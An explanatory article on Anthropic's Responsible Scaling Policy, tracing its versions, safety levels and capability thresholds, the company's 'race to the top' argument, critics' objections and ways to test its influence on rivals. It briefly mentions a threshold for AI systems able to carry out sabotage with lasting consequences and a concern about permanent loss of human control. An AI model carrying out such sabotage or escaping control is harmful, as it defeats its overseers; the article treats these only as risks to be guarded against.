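# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the race to the top

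## Anthropic's scaling policy in brief

The Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary, published rules by which Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, manages catastrophic risk from the models it builds. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The company also hoped the policy would put pressure on other developers to adopt similar safeguards, an effect it calls a "race to the top". Critics say the policy lends respectability to a race that Anthropic is helping to speed up.

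### The company

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic's main product is Claude, a family of large language models that can converse, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires a company to balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Anthropic's incorporation papers, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), give its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity". This wording leaves the company's directors to decide what that means in practice. It contains no rule about when a model is too dangerous to release, which the Responsible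 Scaling Policy was an attempt to supply.

By late 2026 Anthropic was one of the leading frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability then available. A $65 billion funding round that year put its expected value at $965 billion. In October it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the filing also showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. On November 30 chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

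### If-then commitments

Anthropic wrote the policy to deal with dangers that did not yet exist but might arrive quickly. The policy uses if-then commitments, which require stated safeguards to be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic (2023) credited the idea to a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR, were already developing.

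Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic chose this threshold because such models would let many more people do this kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve at the same pace.

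The "then" has two parts. Anthropic must protect the model against misuse well enough to withstand persistent attempts, which it does largely through safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. Without that security, the misuse safeguards do little good, because a thief could run the model elsewhere without the classifiers. Version 2.2 called for strong protection against thieves who do not work for a state, and left protection against states to a higher level.

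Version 2.2 also set out how Anthropic would determine whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic had to fully assess a model when it had at least four times the "effective compute" (a measure of how far training has been scaled up) of the last model fully assessed, or when six months of improvements had accumulated after training. Staff then had to show that the model fell well short of the threshold. If they could not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it, adopt the stronger safeguards and check whether the model also needed the next level up. Anthropic activated its stronger safeguards in May 2025 while still uncertain whether they were necessary.

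### Safety levels and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers a stronger set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic modeled these levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. In its September 2023 announcement, Anthropic placed a chess program at ASL-1, which calls for no special measures. It placed Claude and competing models at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but the information they gave was too unreliable, or too easy to find with a search engine, to matter much. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low-level ability to act on their own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

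Anthropic deliberately left the higher ASLs undefined because they were for systems that nobody had yet built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover germs that exist today. It compared the task of defining them to "building the airplane while flying it", and promised to define each level before training models that needed the one below.

Version 1.0 defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead refers to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe safeguards it already has. It found a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models and prefers to describe the argument for safety a developer should be able to make.

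Version 3.4 contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering help for novices with known weapons and the other help for well-funded teams with new ones. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. The last covers AI that automates research, above all AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observed or expected AI progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

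Anthropic declared the research threshold met on November 10, 2026, in a decision that shows how much judgment applying such a threshold can require. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

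### The versions

Anthropic put nine versions into effect between September 2023 and July 2026.

| Version | Effective date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First definitions of ASL-2 and ASL-3; a commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Clear separation of capability thresholds from safeguards; a new threshold for AI research; looser rules on testing methods |
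| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs of moderate means; two AI research thresholds in place of one |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard, without protection against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; company plans separate from advice to the industry; regular Risk Reports; no general commitment to pause |
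| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised AI research threshold; fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

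Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and helps choose the board's members. No outside authority has to agree. Some revisions, such as version 2.2, loosened the rules, while version 3.2 gave the trust more say over outside review.

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also reports several breaches of its own rules during the policy's first year. For instance, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. Partly in response to the late tests, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

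### Races to the bottom and to the top

A race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety to keep up with less careful rivals, is a collective action problem. Each company does what is best for itself, but all end up worse off than if none had cut safety.

Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model. Each can be careful and spend six more months on safeguards, or be fast. The table shows what each company gains, with A's figure first. The units are invented and account for both profit and the company's own exposure to a disaster.

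| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gains 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast, because it wins B's customers. If B is fast, A gains 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both go fast and gain 2 each, although each would have gained 3 if both had been careful.

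Anthropic explains in version 3.4 why it no longer promises to act alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. In 2023, the same worry led Anthropic to adopt a stricter rule in version 1.0, which measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. This was expressly to avoid a race to the bottom, so that Anthropic could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

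In a race to the top, by contrast, competition pushes companies to match one another's better safety practices. Suppose, in the example, that customers, employees or regulators turn against a company that is visibly less careful than its rival, reducing its gain by 2. A fast company facing a careful one then gains 2 instead of 4, and would gain 3 by matching its rival. One company still has to go first, and it gains only 1 until the other follows. If the penalty for being less careful is below 1, the other never follows and the first mover has fallen behind. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's strategy is about how large that penalty is in the real AI industry.

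### What Anthropic hoped for, and its own verdict

When it published version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed four effects it had hoped the policy would have and judged how each had turned out.

Anthropic intended the policy to act as a "forcing function" inside the company. If safeguards were a condition of launching a model, its large and growing staff would treat them as urgent. Anthropic says this worked. By its account, the need to comply with ASL-3 led it to develop more accurate classifiers, and the whole standard proved feasible at reasonable cost. The classifiers exist, but outsiders can hardly check the company's account of its own motives.

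It also counts the race to the top as a success. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later introduced classifiers against biological weapons. It also says the principles behind these policies helped inform laws in California and New York and a European Union code of practice, which require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute, likewise describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation. The order of events is only limited evidence of Anthropic's influence, because ARC Evals and the British government were promoting the same idea in 2023, and rivals may have been responding to them as much as to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the government's support at the time.

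The consensus about risk that Anthropic hoped for mostly did not form. It had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, the evidence left it in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

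Anthropic had also expected to need some safeguards that no company could manage alone, and hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time they were needed. It cites a report in which RAND, a research organization, judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require assistance from national security agencies. Anthropic concedes that governments have moved slowly and that the political climate has shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

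Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would betray the policy's intent. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals, which it grades publicly, and a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models. It still hopes to influence the rest of the industry by example and advocacy. Version 3.4 also creates a small race to the top in which competitors can lead. If a competitor introduces a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay its own models.

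## How Anthropic has stated the race-to-the-top claim, 2021 to 2026

In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million to build large AI systems that were "steerable, interpretable, and robust" (Anthropic, 2021). Dario Amodei expected the company to concentrate on research at first. The announcement does not mention other developers. Over the next five years, Anthropic developed the claim that it could get them to raise their safety standards. It also changed its account of where the pressure on them would come from and how close it needed to be to the front of AI development.

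### Setting an example, 2022 and 2023

In March 2022, the Amodeis talked about influencing the field in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Dario Amodei said that Anthropic needed large models for its safety research but "shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than anyone else's. He said it should work with models reasonably close to the state of the art, set a good example and encourage others to do the same. Daniela Amodei hoped other organizations would pick up and adapt Anthropic's published safety research. Neither of them expected this to be enough. Daniela Amodei, who had worked at the payments company Stripe, contrasted the many checks on financial firms with the lack of clear guidelines for an AI company that wanted to avoid a race.

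A year later, *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained Anthropic's strategy without using the phrase "race to the top". Anthropic said it worked at the frontier mainly because its research required it. Some dangers might arise only in systems near human level, some safety methods worked only on large models, and convincing evidence that large models were dangerous would have to come from studying them. Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because this research could also speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

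Two passages in the essay point toward the later claim. Anthropic suggested that if safety research also made models more valuable to users, other developers might invest more in it. It also planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The Responsible Scaling Policy followed six months later. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the essay, Andy Matuschak found no discussion of how the company's actions would affect other labs, or of why they would pay attention to its published safety work. The criticism was largely fair, since Anthropic did not develop its remark about more valuable models.

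### The phrase arrives with the policy

When Anthropic announced the policy in September 2023, it wrote that it hoped the system "might create a 'race to the top' dynamic" if frontier labs adopted it as a standard. Competitive incentives would then be "directly channeled into solving safety problems".

Version 1.0 of the policy required Anthropic to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, so the company had to solve the safety problems of one level before it could build models at the next. If every frontier developer followed the same rule, each would need to develop safeguards quickly to keep up in capability. This would work even if customers and employees did not care about safety, but every serious competitor would have to adopt the rule and keep to it, because a company not bound by it could keep training more capable models without the safeguards.

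Anthropic expressed the same hope to the British government. That autumn, in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei extended it to countries, hoping that "both companies and countries build off each others' ideas". He called scaling policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He told companies writing their own policies that executives had to be closely involved, and said he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months. A commenter on the published remarks objected that this approach "still allows a race to AGI in the first place". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

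### The interviews of 2024 and 2025

By November 2024 Amodei was calling the race to the top Anthropic's "theory of change", its account of how its actions would bring about the result it wanted. His main example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Anthropic had worked on it for three or four years without any commercial use and published the results. Other companies then started interpretability teams. Amodei thought Anthropic's work had inspired some of them, while others were afraid of looking less responsible. The copying took away Anthropic's advantage, so it had to find something new to lead on.

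In this account, the pressure comes from reputation. A company protecting its reputation can choose how much to copy, whereas the 2023 rule would have stopped it from building its next model. It may also copy the appearance of a good practice without the substance. Amodei said he wanted the substance and that researchers are sophisticated enough to look for it. He did not mind who won, as long as the companies copied one another's good practices.

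Amodei was interviewed on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). The host, Alex Kantrowitz, told him that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believed Amodei thought only he could build AI safely and so wanted to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and cited the race to the top as proof that he wanted other companies to succeed at safety too.

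The scaling policy was now his "key example". He said people inside other companies were already trying to produce similar policies, and that Anthropic's policy gave them "permission" because they could tell their leaders that a competitor was doing it. He also said "it helps to be a powerful commercial competitor", whereas in 2022 he had wanted Anthropic to stay only reasonably close to the state of the art.

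Nvidia rejected the description, telling Fortune (2025) that lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" was not a race to the top. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they cover, and open-source AI is software that anyone can download and modify. Nvidia had its own interest in the dispute because Anthropic also supported export controls on advanced chips.

### The essays of 2026

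In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) presented the race to the top as a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it too fast. He argued that if careful companies refused, people would lose AI's benefits or authoritarian powers would control it, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic had tried to show that a company could be careful and still succeed commercially, and so to "make safety something on which AI companies compete". But by September 2026, when he published the essay, Amodei no longer thought this was enough. He called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, and described this plan too as a way to encourage a race to the top.

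In October, Amodei defended the strategy by citing decisions such as holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away Chinese-controlled companies (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026).

Amodei (2026) gave his fullest statement of the claim in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that by building AI carefully and encouraging others to do the same, Anthropic could leave the world facing less danger from AI than if the company had never existed. In 2023 Anthropic had only hoped that its policy "might" start a race to the top. Amodei now called the effects "very strong" and wrote that the company's record validated the strategy, though he also said the company had made many mistakes.

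He defined a "race to the top" as a company showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them. He denied that it meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He acknowledged a "real tension" in the strategy, because a company in the lead can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he added that the strategy still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully.

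Some critics think the denial does not fit what Anthropic does. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) inferred from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on safety research. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. The two views are compatible, because a company can race and still set an example.

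### Five channels of influence

In the November essay Amodei described five ways in which one company's good practices could affect the rest of the industry.

**Published safety techniques.** Anthropic publishes a method, and other companies adopt it without paying for the research. In the 2025 interview, Amodei gave interpretability and constitutional AI as examples. In constitutional AI, a model learns partly by judging answers against a written list of principles. This can work without pressure on rivals, because they may adopt a technique that is useful to them. For the same reason, it probably works less well for safeguards that cost money and don't improve the product, such as better protection against theft.

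**Job candidates.** Frontier developers compete for the same researchers. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He describes this channel in more detail than the others, but the evidence in the essay is his own recollection.

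Customers may prefer a supplier with better safety practices, in which case a less careful company loses sales. Amodei makes a weaker claim here, saying only that there is "sometimes" a similar dynamic among customers.

Press coverage can make one company look careless beside another. Amodei makes the same cautious claim about media as about customers, although in 2024 he said that no one wants to look like the irresponsible actor. Reporters usually know less about a company's internal practices than a specialist job candidate does, so coverage is more likely to reward companies for appearing responsible.

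When a company publishes detailed analyses of the dangers of its models, the public and its representatives can oversee the industry better. If the analyses lead to binding laws, they could affect even a developer that does not care about its reputation. But that depends on governments, which Anthropic has found slow to act.

Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that many separate choices in a market can produce a good result that nobody planned. He thinks people underestimate the effects because they are often implicit and decentralized. He may be right, but effects like that are also hard for an outsider to confirm.

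### What the policy adds

The policy set out Anthropic's practices in public, so a competitor could copy them without having to guess what Anthropic was doing and why. It also gave outsiders something to measure Anthropic against. In version 1.0, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" meant to establish "clear expectations and accountability". For example, the tests that finished three days late in the policy's first year were a breach only because Anthropic had published a deadline.

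Anthropic later made its intention to export its rules explicit in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which says that the management of AI risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A written policy is easier to export than a general habit of caution because an employee at another company can show it to an executive and ask for the same thing, as Amodei says some did.

Competitors can copy a weaker policy as easily as a stronger one. After the February 2026 rewrite, the person who had led it expressed hope in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that other companies would make similar changes. GovAI hoped they would copy the new Risk Reports, but worried they would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

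The rewrite also removed most of the mechanism Anthropic described in 2023. The policy no longer includes a general promise to pause, so it no longer makes safety a firm condition of building the next model. It now has to influence competitors mainly through reputation, persuasion and law.

### The argument in five premises

Amodei has not set out the argument as a formal proof, but his statements amount to five premises:

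1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. A careful developer can show that good safeguards are affordable.
3. Competitors will then feel pressure to match those safeguards.
4. The pressure is stronger when the careful developer is at the front.
5. The resulting gain in safety outweighs the harm from speeding up the field.

If all five are true, Anthropic makes the world safer by building frontier models. If the first is false, Anthropic could reduce the risk by not building them. If the third is false, its own models might be safer, but it would have little effect on other developers' models.

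The first premise is a forecast. Several companies already build frontier models, so others would very likely carry on without Anthropic, though perhaps more slowly. Amodei goes further and calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Feasibility is a factual question, but desirability depends on how one weighs the risks of continuing against the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first.

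The claim that safeguards are affordable is probably the easiest of the five to test. Anthropic has said it met its ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, and it has grown quickly while doing so. But this is evidence only about the safeguards companies have tried so far, which do not include security against the most capable state attackers. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

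The claims about pressure are also empirical, but they are harder to test because they depend on what competitors would have done anyway. The fourth premise also requires comparing the influence of a leader with that of a company close behind. Amodei leaves the size of that difference open in his footnote.

The last premise is largely a judgment. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10 percent without Anthropic. If Anthropic's influence on safety cuts this by a fifth, to 8 percent, faster progress would have to raise the risk by a quarter, back to 10 percent, to cancel the benefit. If Anthropic's influence cuts the risk by only a twentieth, to 9.5 percent, a relative increase of just over 5 percent would cancel it. Nobody can measure these quantities well. People who think careful engineering can solve most of the problem will tend to expect a larger benefit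 than people who think nobody yet knows how to control very capable AI.

### The objection that rivals run both races

On December 2, 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) disputed the last premise in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so that it can also race to the top, and that it pushes its competitors to run both races. A competitor may copy Anthropic's safety policy, but it will also try to catch up with Anthropic's models.

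This objection can hold even if the channels of influence work. Mowshowitz calls the effect of job candidates "a cool dynamic" and thinks its results are usually good. The smaller worry there is that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so other companies may get a false impression of how much a practice matters to recruits.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the "top" is too low. If Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, then competitors that match them will still be unsafe and will have reached dangerous capabilities sooner. This is the case in the numerical example where better practices cut the risk by only a twentieth. A company can also win a race to the top by being better than its rivals, even if its practices are not good enough.

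Mowshowitz also uses Amodei's footnote. If a company can lead on safety from second place, or from a tie for first, then Anthropic has to justify its existence and also show that the extra influence it gains by being in front is worth the extra speed. This seems to be the strongest part of the objection, because it holds even for someone who accepts that other developers will build powerful AI anyway. Amodei could reply that a company well behind the leaders would lose influence over its competitors and access to the models it needs for research, but that is a reason to stay close to the front, not necessarily to lead.

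How serious the objection is depends on how hard the safety problem turns out to be. In the earlier post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the company "great" if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, and the outlook grim for everyone if they are well beyond it.

Amodei answers in the November essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is some evidence that the company is sincere, but it does not settle whether competitors sped up in response to its models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

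## What evidence would show that the strategy works

Testing Amodei's central claim requires comparing the real world with one in which Anthropic never existed. Nobody can observe that world, so the evidence has to be indirect. It has to show that Anthropic made its rivals safer, and that this benefit outweighed the harm Anthropic did by speeding up AI.

### The problem of the counterfactual

Anthropic's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the company. The effect of its policy is separate, because Anthropic could have built the same models without publishing any rules. Rivals would then have faced the same competition but had no policy to copy. Evidence that they copied it is therefore a reason to value the policy, but a much weaker reason to want another frontier developer.

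In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei described the years since he left OpenAI as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But in a good experiment the two groups do not affect each other, and the race to the top is the claim that Anthropic does affect its competitors. If Anthropic made OpenAI more careful, comparing the two companies would understate Anthropic's effect, because both would have improved. The comparison would also mislead if competition from Anthropic made OpenAI rush, since Anthropic would then look careful only because OpenAI had become hasty.

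### Tests of influence on rivals

Seven tests help to judge whether a rival changed because of Anthropic. None of them is enough alone.

| Test | Stronger evidence of influence | Weaker evidence, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The rival began after Anthropic acted | The rival had already begun |
| Specific features | The rival copied details it could easily have chosen differently | The two companies share only a general idea |
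| Testimony | People at the rival credit Anthropic | Only Anthropic makes the claim |
| Common cause | Nobody else was asking for the change | A government or research group asked both companies for it |
| Practice | The rival changed its tests, staffing or products | The rival changed only its documents |
| Cost | The rival gave up money, time or customers | The change was free or profitable |
| Durability | The rival kept the change when competition made it inconvenient | The rival dropped it |

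Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic's policy. His claim relies on the order of events, which can rule out influence if a rival acted first but can't prove it if the rival acted later. Amodei had worked on Anthropic's policy for three months, so a rival that published a few months after Anthropic may have started before it saw Anthropic's version. He also acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes follows the others.

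Specific details shared by a rival's policy and Anthropic's are better evidence of Anthropic's influence than a shared general idea. Any company worried about dangerous AI might decide to test its models before release. A rival is less likely to decide independently to repeat its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, as Anthropic did, because nothing about the problem requires that number. GovAI writes that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but a general resemblance could also come from a common source.

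The obvious candidate is METR, which was already developing the idea when Anthropic wrote its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch it. A company that heard about it from METR might have adopted it without Anthropic. Anthropic could still deserve some credit for going first, if its example gave people at that company the "permission" Amodei described. One way to separate the two influences is to check whether rivals also adopted features that Anthropic added to METR's proposal.

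Testimony is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. Anthropic benefits from being seen as a leader, while its rivals gain little by admitting that they followed, so one such admission from a rival's staff is stronger evidence than several claims by Anthropic. Even then, the staff may have used Anthropic's example to win an argument for something they already wanted. In that case, Anthropic helped bring about the decision but was not the reason they wanted it.

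The test of cost is needed because companies adopt useful techniques without any pressure. Karnofsky noted in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that constitutional AI and training on people's ratings of a model's answers had spread throughout the industry. Some people argue that this shows they are commercial improvements more than safety measures. Karnofsky wants Anthropic to make safeguards so cheap that rivals will adopt them, and a cheap safeguard may prevent a great deal of harm. But a rival's adoption of a cheap safeguard is little evidence that it would accept an expensive one.

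Karnofsky's main example of how corporate pledges spread comes from animal welfare. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization he then helped run, funded advocates who asked grocers and fast food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. Once some companies had agreed, others followed quickly. He put adherence at about 50 percent or perhaps more, and said advocates protested again when companies fell short. The campaign shows that promises can spread through an industry faster than companies carry them out. It is weaker support for Anthropic's strategy, because the pressure came from protesters rather than a leading company.

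Promises are likely to be weakest when they become hard to keep. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expects a company that made a safety commitment only to look good to abandon it once it clearly restricts what the company can do. Until a rival has had to give up something significant to follow its framework, the framework has not been shown to last.

Anthropic's influence can also lower standards. GovAI feared that rivals might weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as the reason. That would be good evidence that they follow Anthropic, even though it would set back the race to the top.

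### Measuring whether companies keep their commitments

The most thorough published attempt to compare AI companies' promises with their practice covers a different set of promises, eight voluntary commitments that the White House first secured in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on those commitments, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the answers and settled the rest with their coauthors.

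The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, Anthropic scored 80 percent and Apple came last at 13 percent. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, which costs money and is largely invisible to customers. One would expect this pattern if companies mostly keep the promises that suit them, although some may have had good reasons not to disclose their security measures.

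These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that did the work but published nothing got no credit, and a company could get credit for a modest step. Meta, for example, earned the child protection point for working with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected.

The scores also cannot show that the promises caused the behavior. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge what would have happened without that commitment.

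The same method could test Anthropic's influence, but it would need scores from before and after September 2023, both for companies that compete closely with Anthropic for staff and customers and for companies that do not. If the close competitors improved more, that would support the idea of a race to the top. It would not be conclusive, because the largest developers also face the most attention from governments and the press, which could explain the improvement.

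### Weighing influence against acceleration

Even strong evidence of influence would not settle whether Anthropic has made the world safer. In an essay about leaving Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith weighs the useful things that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do against Anthropic's part in intensifying the race, bringing forward powerful AI and developing it in risky ways.

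A simple formula makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that Anthropic's influence cuts the total risk of catastrophe by a fraction *a*, and that the acceleration it causes raises the risk by a fraction *b*. The risk is then multiplied by

(1 − *a*)(1 + *b*).

The numbers in this example are invented. If Anthropic's influence reduces risk by 10 percent (*a* = 0.10) and the acceleration increases it by 5 percent (*b* = 0.05), the result is 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945, so risk falls by 5.5 percent. If *b* is 0.15 instead, the result is 0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035, so risk rises by 3.5 percent. Risk is unchanged when *b* = *a*/(1 − *a*), which is about 0.11 when *a* is 0.10. This break-even point is slightly above *a* because the acceleration multiplies a risk that Anthropic's influence has already reduced.

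The formula does not include the starting level of risk, so two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and 40 percent can still agree about whether Anthropic raises or lowers it. The formula fails only when the starting risk is close to 100 percent, because a probability cannot exceed that.

Supporters tend to think *b* is small. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that if everyone who shared his worries about AI stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to win and would take the investment and much of the talent. He thought their absence would be bad on balance. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and he said he was not a neutral party.

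His argument also limits how large *a* can be. If many developers do not believe in the risks, as he says, they have little reason to copy an expensive safeguard from Anthropic. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a skeptical post, raises a related doubt about whether Anthropic can gain much of a lead while the rest of the world is racing too. It argues that without such a lead, the company's plan to automate AI research does not seem to make sense.

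*On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* asks whether a company is scaling responsibly if it leads someone else to scale irresponsibly, and counts that harm whoever is at fault. *Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative* judged that Claude 3 was unlikely to hurry OpenAI's next release, but suggested that competition might lead OpenAI to invest less in making its models safe than it would with a larger lead. The post also credited Anthropic with improving OpenAI's safety research and commitments. If it is right about both effects on safety, counting only OpenAI's new safety policies would overstate the benefit.

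### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is the risk from Anthropic's own models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk from all other developers would be 20 percent without Anthropic. In the favorable example above, Anthropic reduces it to 18.9 percent. If its own models add more than about 1.1 percentage points, the total risk is higher than it would be without Anthropic. Carlsmith believes Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or helping to cause, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A commenter on *When AI Builds Itself* argued that a company should keep racing only if its models are safer than its competitors' by enough to outweigh the acceleration it causes. Meeting that condition depends on Anthropic's ability to make its own models safe, and evidence that it influences rivals does not show that it has this ability.

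The formula also doesn't account for who would have taken Anthropic's place. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company more careful, or others might have started a more careful company. In either case the world without Anthropic would be safer than it first appears, and *a* would be smaller. But if the same money and talent had gone to a less careful company, Anthropic would deserve more credit for safety and less blame for speed.

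Another omission is that the weakest company's safeguards may matter more than the average. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the fewest safeguards. Karnofsky replied that, in general, if the more careful companies hold most of the resources, their AI systems can help detect and stop dangerous ones. He conceded that there would be a problem if the less careful companies were not behind. His reply seems stronger for AI systems that try to seize power than for biological weapons, where a single success could be enough.

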